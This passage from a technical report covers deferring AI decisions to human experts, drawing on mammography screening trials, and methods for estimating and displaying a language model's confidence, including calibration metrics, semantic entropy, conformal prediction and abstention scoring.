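Jain and colleagues set a single cut-off on the AI's confidence. In learning to defer, a model learns from examples which cases to hand over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. The predictor *m* answers cases, and the rejector *r* equals 1 for cases that go to the expert and 0 for cases that stay with the predictor. The aim is to minimise the error rate of the whole system:

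$$L(m,r) = \Pr[\,m(x)\neq y,\; r(x)=0\,] \;+\; \Pr[\,h\neq y,\; r(x)=1\,]$$

Here *y* is the right answer and *h* is the expert's answer. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers deferral to several experts, who may be people or other models, and gives each its own cost, so a designer can weigh a cheap generalist against an expensive specialist. It also covers a two-stage version where the predictor already exists and developers train only the deferral rule.

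Developers can't minimise this error rate directly. Training adjusts a model's numbers in small steps, and a small step usually changes none of its answers, so the error count doesn't show which direction is better. Developers instead minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate is consistent, which means that minimising it leads to the best possible system, provided that the model can represent any function. Real models are more limited, so *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar et al., 2023) proposes a surrogate with a different guarantee. If the chosen type of model includes a predictor and rejector that together make no errors, minimising this surrogate will find such a pair.

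Training the predictor and rejector together lets the predictor specialise. A predictor trained alone uses some of its capacity on cases the expert would get right anyway, while one trained with a rejector can leave those cases to the expert and improve where the expert is weak. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, analyse how much this helps. They also design methods that choose which cases to show the expert during training, so that developers need fewer human answers.

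Those human answers are often hard to get. For each training case, developers need the right answer and an answer the expert gave without seeing the AI's. They also need enough cases of the kind the system will defer. Suppose the designer in the 1,000-case example had tested her reviewer on only 40 unsure cases and seen four errors. The reviewer's true error rate on such cases could plausibly be from about 3% to 24%. At the top of that range, deferral would prevent about 12 errors instead of 40.

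Hospitals usually cannot retrain the AI products they buy. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, an add-on model that decides when the AI should defer to clinicians. For each past case, it needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. From these it estimates how sensitivity and specificity would change at each possible score if clinicians decided instead of the AI. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The designer chooses how much weight to give each, and CoDoC defers at the scores where clinicians would do better on balance. Since few past cases have any particular score, it smooths the estimates across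 neighbouring scores. Smoothing improved results when past cases were scarce and made almost no difference when they were plentiful.

On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading while finding as many cancers. It also reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The results for tuberculosis were mixed. On chest X-rays from screening centres in Bangladesh, deferring some cases to a radiologist reduced false positives for three of five commercial AI systems, but not for the two most accurate. To find out whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two, Dvijotham and colleagues trained CoDoC on the test cases, which would normally invalidate a test. Even then, it barely improved on the AI alone. The radiologists were much less accurate than these two systems, and the confidence scores did not identify a group of X-rays that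 the radiologists read better than the AI. A hospital with suitable records could run the same check before it pays for a deferral system.

All these results come from simulations that reuse decisions clinicians made while reading the ordinary mix of cases. A clinician who receives only deferred cases sees more disease, knows that the AI was unsure, and may lose practice on routine cases, so her error rate could differ from the one in the records.

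### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested risk triage on real patients. It randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, a commercial AI system, Transpara (version 1.7.0), first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The developers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations.

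One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were supposed to turn on the marks only at the end of their reading. They were instructed to recall women with roughly the top 1% of risk scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Radiologists made the final decision, and recalled only 38.9% of this group. If the software failed to give a score, the examination received the usual double reading.

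| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10, so most had a single reader. This reduced the number of readings by 44.2%.

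The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, tested whether this rate was at most 20% higher with AI-supported screening than with standard screening. The ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met that limit. The trial didn't establish a reduction, since its results are also compatible with an 18% increase, but the press text that ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) credits AI support with a 12% reduction.

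The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Because participants were assigned at random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that many of the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Detecting a cancer years early can save a life if it is dangerous, but leads to needless treatment if it would never have caused trouble. Somewhat reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were invasive and small, and the AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers (abnormal cells that have not spread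 into surrounding tissue) than the control group.

MASAI can't show how well the AI would have done alone, or how much a single reader added, because at least one radiologist read every examination. It also can't separate the effect of triage from the effect of the marks. Most examinations in the AI group had one reader fewer than those in the control group, but the radiologists also had a risk score and, for the riskier images, marks. The marks may account for most of the extra cancers found while triage only saved time, or the scores may have prompted radiologists to look harder at risky images. A trial could separate these effects by adding a group in which two radiologists read every image with the marks. Results may also differ elsewhere, because MASAI used one AI system and one brand of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

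### Leaving the low-risk cases to the AI

The German PRAIM study offers some evidence on whether anyone needs to read the mammograms that an AI tags as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened 461,818 women. Two radiologists read each examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist using the viewer judged one of these normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

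When at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Recall rates were about the same. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway.

These detection rates depend on a large statistical correction. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer, and some read the normal examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. This gave the AI group an easier mix of cases, with less cancer. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and reweighted the data to balance the two groups on reader pair and AI tag. Before this correction, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so more than half of the estimated gain comes from the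 correction. The result held up under several checks of the method, but it is weaker evidence than MASAI's, which comes from random assignment.

In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving all of these examinations unread would have reduced reading by 56.7%, with detection still 16.7% higher than in the control group. However, 20 is a minimum, because the radiologists knew about the tag and may have missed cancers that they would otherwise have seen. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert. Any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed would appear only in later follow-up.

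The AITIC trial put full deferral into practice. According to a summary from the French Institut national du cancer, 31,301 women had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024, and the researchers applied two strategies to them in parallel. One was standard double reading, and in the other, the AI cleared low-risk examinations by itself and two radiologists read the rest with its support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the AI cleared 19,917 examinations, which cut the number of readings from 62,602 to 22,768. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, but recalls rose by 14.8%, which exceeded the trial's margin. The AI strategy recalled none of the women whom the AI had cleared, so all of its recalls, including the additional ones, came from the 11,384 examinations that radiologists read with AI support.

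AI can save work at one stage and add it at another, for example through extra recalls. In their review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that triage roughly halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second reader with an AI may save less, because people then settle more disagreements in arbitration. The estimate of *r* in the threshold rule should therefore include every human reading that a deferral causes, including those in arbitration.

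### Choosing and resetting the threshold

A stricter threshold sends more cases to a person, which catches more errors but saves less work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study, modelled two triage rules. One would have reduced workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine double reading had found. The other would have reduced workload by 37% and missed none of those cancers. A difference of one cancer is too small to show that the second rule is safer. When errors are rare, a clinic may need tens of thousands of past cases to find out which of two thresholds misses fewer.

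A threshold that works on past cases may also fail on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from five British screening services, followed by a live run at 12 sites that did not affect anyone's care. In the live run, the data had shifted, so the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. If the AI had been making decisions at the old threshold, it would have deferred a different share of cases than planned.

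Software updates can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), a Norwegian study, compared two versions of a mammography AI that scores risk from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that kept MASAI's rule that two readers review any mammogram scored 10 would, after such an update, no longer be using exactly the arrangement the trial tested. Before updating, it could run the new version on past cases with known outcomes and move the cut-off if the scores have changed.

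## Estimating how likely an AI answer is to be wrong

A deferral threshold works only if the AI's confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Developers can get a language model's confidence score from the probabilities it assigns to its words, a number or phrase it writes when asked how confident it is, agreement among its repeated answers to the same question, or a second model that looks for errors.

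### Calibration and discrimination

An AI that answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and gives 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches how often it is right. But its scores have no discrimination, since right and wrong answers get the same number. A reviewer with time to check 20 answers would have to pick them at random, and would find on average four of the 20 errors. Another AI might give the same answers but attach 99% confidence to the right ones and 95% to the wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, but a reviewer who checks the 20 answers with the lowest scores will find every error.

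Researchers commonly evaluate confidence estimates with the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. To compute the ECE, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both.

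$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar p_b - \bar y_b\bigr| \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

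| | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence every time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 99% when right, 95% when wrong | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |

The AI whose scores don't help the reviewer gets a slightly better Brier score, because the Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. AUROC is more useful to a designer who wants to know which answers to check. One who wants to weigh the probability of error against the cost of a review needs calibration too. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. The table puts 95% and 99% in the same bin, and separating them would raise the ECE from 0.18 to 0.20.

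Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough past answers that people have marked right or wrong, developers can replace each raw score with the accuracy they observed at that score. One method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as the raw score rises. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, applied it to scores derived from GPT-4o's uncertainty phrases, and average ECE on three sets of maths and medical questions fell from 0.13 to 0.03. But the curve can't reverse the order of any two scores, so it can't fix a score that ranks answers badly.

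In a test on open mathematical problems, a model's forecasts of its own success were very poorly calibrated but discriminated usefully between problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every conjecture would have scored. The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures to which it had given 75% or more, and five of the other 70. The top group would therefore be a sensible place for a mathematician to start, even though its success rate was far below the forecasts.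 Because there were only nine successes, the AUROC is uncertain, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.9. The model also made its forecasts before attempting the problems, which is a different task from judging a finished answer.

### Token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities that a language model gave to each token (word or word fragment) in its answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers multiply more numbers below 1, so developers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean:

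$$\text{confidence} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

Here *x* is the question and *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>T</sub> are the answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product of the probabilities is 0.36 and the confidence is 0.71. Another common measure is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

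These scores cost almost nothing, because the model computes the probabilities anyway. However, the companies that sell the strongest models often don't release them.

Pretraining tends to make token probabilities well calibrated. It penalises the model more when it gave the real text less probability, so if the model were systematically overconfident, making its probabilities less extreme would reduce the penalty. Later training can undo this. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, fine-tuning often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, which makes the model look more certain.

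Token probabilities also measure confidence in a particular wording, while the reviewer wants to know how confident the model is in the claim. A model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", so each looks doubtful even though all three give the same answer.

Entropy may help locate a mistake in a long chain of reasoning. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that entropy rises sharply at the step where the reasoning first goes wrong and stays higher in the invalid steps that follow. These differences are averages, so before a system highlights such steps for a reviewer, its designer would need to know how many sound steps have similar spikes.

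### Confidence that the model states

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few words to the output.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions needed spatial reasoning or exact arithmetic, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing among four options with 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, while five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models at the time, came last at 0.367. Nearly all its confidence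 scores were either close to 25% or above 80%.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% correctly. If each had always given their overall accuracy as their confidence, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. The volunteer improved on that baseline by far more than Gemini did, perhaps because people can easily tell when they are guessing about something like a kiosk. More computation improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but its score at high effort was slightly worse, at 0.121.

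A model's stated confidence is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. Overconfidence is therefore greatest on the cases where a reviewer most needs a warning. A correction fitted to an ordinary mix of questions will also probably be too small for a batch of difficult ones.

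### Phrases such as "very likely"

Many assistants use phrases that express doubt. Duan and colleagues compared how people interpret such phrases with how often GPT-4o, an older model, was right when it used them. They took the human interpretations from average ratings in earlier psychological research. For GPT-4o, they fitted a value to each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers to science questions were right.

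| Phrase | Human reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| "Very likely" | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| "I think" | 0.630 | 0.710 |

By this measure, "I think" from GPT-4o was a better sign of a correct answer than "very likely". The zero for "likely" more plausibly reflects a shortage of examples than answers that were never right, so the fitted values are safer as a rough ranking than as probabilities.

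If a model uses an uncertainty phrase differently from people but consistently, users could still learn what level of confidence it stands for. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many did not contradict it, then averaged the results for all sentences containing a given phrase. For GPT-5, a phrase's average predicted the internal confidence of new sentences with a typical error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had lower errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its phrases were easy to predict and carried little information because they all stood for nearly the same confidence, with a standard deviation of only 8%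 of the average.

Most models' phrases stayed in a similar order from one dataset to another. Much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and it fell for most of the other models too. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedged, but usually little from which hedge it used.

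### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model gives a different date each time someone asks for the same person's birthday, at most one of the dates can be right. This disagreement is a sign that the model is guessing.

The simplest score is the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is what Jain and colleagues used in their fact-checking system. It works when answers are short and uniform, such as "accurate" or "inaccurate". Free text needs another step, because two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generate ten answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose. If *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of answers in group *c*,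 the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy of the sampled answers is zero if they all mean the same thing. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen 0.5B, a very small model, on a multiple-choice question whose answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five answers. The token entropy of the model's original answer, D, was 0.000, indicating complete certainty. If the samples had been drawn from the same probabilities, nearly all would have been D, so the two figures probably come from different settings. Developers who compare such scores should check that the settings match.

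Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. The models were small by current standards (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral). A version that uses only the model's text, without token probabilities, did about as well. But the method needs about ten times as much computation for each answer, plus 90 judgements to compare every pair of ten answers in both directions. Long texts need even more. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question.

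Grouping can go wrong when answers differ in their level of detail. One model gave the launch of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method counted this as disagreement. A more serious weakness is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions, which models pick up from their training text, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token probabilities could in principle catch some of these errors, because a model may repeat a wrong answer while assigning its words a low probability.

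### Probes and verifier models

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. Developers collect answers that they have marked right or wrong, and fit weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

is high for the right ones, where **h** is the list of activations. Running the probe costs next to nothing, but it requires access to the inside of the model, which customers of commercial models rarely have.

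On the misconception questions, probes reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.92, far above semantic entropy. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, semantic entropy outperformed a simple probe, which averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. A probe can learn to recognise errors that a model makes consistently, but only if the marked examples resemble the cases it will be used on. Semantic entropy needs no marked examples, so it is the safer choice for unfamiliar questions.

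A verifier is a model that reads a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is right. It needs only text as input and requires at least one more model call. In a version called P(True), the model that gave the answer is shown it beside some alternatives, and the score is the probability the model gives to the word "True". P(True) averaged 0.698 in the same experiments and improved with model size. Verifiers can miss the same errors as the model they check, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

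Some fields have exact checkers. Khaitan and colleagues checked the solutions to their conjectures with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Even so, two of the model's 11 solutions worked only because the written problem left out conditions. They solved the problem as written but not the conjecture mathematicians had in mind, so the researchers excluded them.

### Prediction sets

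Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a prediction set, a list of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. In its basic form, it needs a fixed list of labels and some calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each calibration case, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A high score means that the model did badly.
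2. Find the rank of the cut-off, ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of cases and α the permitted error rate. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.15.

Here are two invented chest X-rays:

| Label | Confident case | Unsure case |
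|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Heart failure | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Lung cancer | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| No disease | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Prediction set** | Pneumonia | Pneumonia, heart failure, lung cancer |

The method works because the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the case comes from the same source as the calibration cases. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the right label. This holds even for a poor model, though a poor model produces large sets.

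The 90% is an average over cases. If the sets contain the right label for 95% of 900 common cases and 45% of 100 rare ones, overall coverage is 90%, but patients with rare conditions get little protection. No method can guarantee the rate for every kind of case without further assumptions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) traces this result to Vovk, Lei and Wasserman. The rate is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 99 calibration cases, a particular cut-off's true coverage will usually be between about 83% and 95%.

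If conditions change, the guarantee no longer applies. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others. Standard statistical tests detected a shift in all eight, but their readings were almost unrelated to how far coverage fell. In the worst cases, the models became more confident as they became less accurate. An organisation therefore needs a steady supply of new cases with known answers to check whether its prediction sets still work.

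### Answering "I don't know"

A system can also use its confidence to decide whether to answer. Most tests discourage abstaining because they score it no higher than a wrong answer. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. This is above zero only if

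$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The results for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA show how much the scoring matters:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Score with no penalty | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −56.2 | −4.8 |

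Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are serious. With both models instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was right slightly more often than o4-mini (21.8% against 20.2%). Its lower accuracy in the table was therefore due to its abstentions.

They also tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models, which generated two answers and abstained if the answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard looked harmful because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The choice of scoring can therefore decide whether a developer adopts a safeguard. It is less clear whether new leaderboards would lead companies to build models that guess less, but training can reduce guessing. In *Rewarding Intellectual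 Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Ordinary users rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be. A hospital or law firm could put that in its instructions, but the model may not follow them accurately. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more often than before. Without the safeguard, though, each still scored below zero, which is worse than if it had answered nothing.

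## Showing uncertainty to the user

How well reviewers use a confidence score depends on how good the score is and how it is displayed. In one 2026 experiment, highlighting the doubtful words in an AI's answers made people more willing to accept the answers.

### What each display asks of the reader

Designers have six main options, and each leaves the reader with some work.

| Display | Example | What the reader has to do |
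|---|---|---|
| Number | "85% confident" | Work out what the 85% measures, and decide how low a score calls for a check |
| Phrase | "I'm not sure, but..." | Turn the phrase into a rough likelihood |
| Colour or label | A red light, or "low confidence" | Accept the designer's view of where "low" begins |
| List of alternatives | Pneumonia, heart failure or lung cancer | Choose among them using her own knowledge |
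| Highlighted words or steps | A red background behind a dose | Work out which claim is in doubt, and why |
| One warning for everything | "AI can make mistakes" | Decide without help which answers to check |

Readers disagree about what a confidence percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young Americans who used AI at least weekly. Some took a chatbot's confidence to be the probability that its answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. If clinicians differ in the same way, one who sees 90% beside the aspirin recommendation may look for a wrong detail, while another may assume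 that the system has already checked it.

Phrases such as "very likely" avoid false precision, but people interpret them differently, and a model's phrasing may not match its accuracy. GPT-4o, for example, was right less often when it said "very likely" than when it said "I think". A colour or label takes the least effort to read because the designer has already set the cut-off, but the right cut-off depends on how much harm an error could do. A score of 90% might be shown in green for advice about a houseplant and in red for a drug dose.

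A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't separate reliable answers from unreliable ones, though it can lower trust in all of them. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about an LLM's limitations reduced over-trust. But many users already know that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate responses in the past 30 days. All but 39 checked responses at least some of the time, and only 14 always did. These users could use help deciding which answers to check, which a general warning doesn't provide.

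### Doubt in the model's own words

Much of the recent work builds on *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) on how people respond when a language model expresses doubt. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, who adapted its measures for their own study, people relied less on wrong answers that came with "I'm not sure, but...". The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective, although it conveys much the same information. Rewording such a phrase to suit a product's style may therefore weaken it, so developers should test the exact wording that users will see.

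A phrase like this covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show the reader which claim to check.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more precise signals would help. They recruited 275 Americans online, nearly all with a degree and none with a medical job, and kept the 192 who passed their screening and attention checks. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from written AI answers, of which four were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

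The researchers assigned 48 people to each of four versions:

- No uncertainty signal.
- A bar with one percentage for the whole answer. The model supplied the number when asked.
- A diagram that split the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The model supplied these numbers too, and the researchers then adjusted them with a published method.
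- A red background behind individual words, darker where the model had given a word a lower probability. Readers could hover over a word to see its score, or hide the highlights below a threshold.

The answers had the same text in all four versions. The table gives estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Significant differences from the version without a signal are in bold.

| | No signal | Whole answer | Steps | Words |
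|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | **73.0%** |
| Agreed when it was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No clear change | **31.8%** | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | **24.7%** | No clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | **4.09** | **3.96** | 4.16 |
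| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Word-level highlights raised agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong. Since half the answers were wrong, the two effects roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not improve. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by almost five points and the highlights would have looked successful. But a banner urging people to agree with the AI could have produced the same gain. Evaluators therefore need to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

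Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the highlights reassured people locally. Perhaps a few red words made everything else look safe. The effect may not be general, because Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. They also cite a study of programmers who worked faster when the system highlighted code they were likely to edit. Those highlights showed programmers where they probably had something to do, whereas a low token probability may only mean that the model could have chosen a different word.

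People who saw step-level scores checked less, and Villavicencio and colleagues think they treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. Twelve of the 48 did no checking, compared with four or five in each of the other groups that saw scores. They searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%), while people without a signal showed no significant difference, so the diagram may have helped them skip some useless searches. But they accepted wrong answers as often as people without a signal, and took about as long. Giving up outside evidence could do more harm to a reviewer who is good at checking than it did to these participants, whose checks often failed. One reported carefully verifying information on the web and still got only half the questions right.

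We can't tell from these results which level of detail is best. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, an old model by 2026, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty scores because they wanted to reproduce the overconfidence of real systems. A wrong answer with a high confidence score will mislead even a reader who understands the display perfectly. The three displays also used different methods to compute the score, so the word-level result may reflect a weakness of token probabilities more than of highlighting.

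A follow-up experiment could test whether the problem is the display or the scores. Everyone would see the same display, but some people would get accurate scores and others would get those scores shuffled among the answers. If both groups did equally badly, the display would be at fault, or people would be ignoring it. If only the group with shuffled scores did badly, the designer should work on the scores.

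### Labels, percentages and source icons

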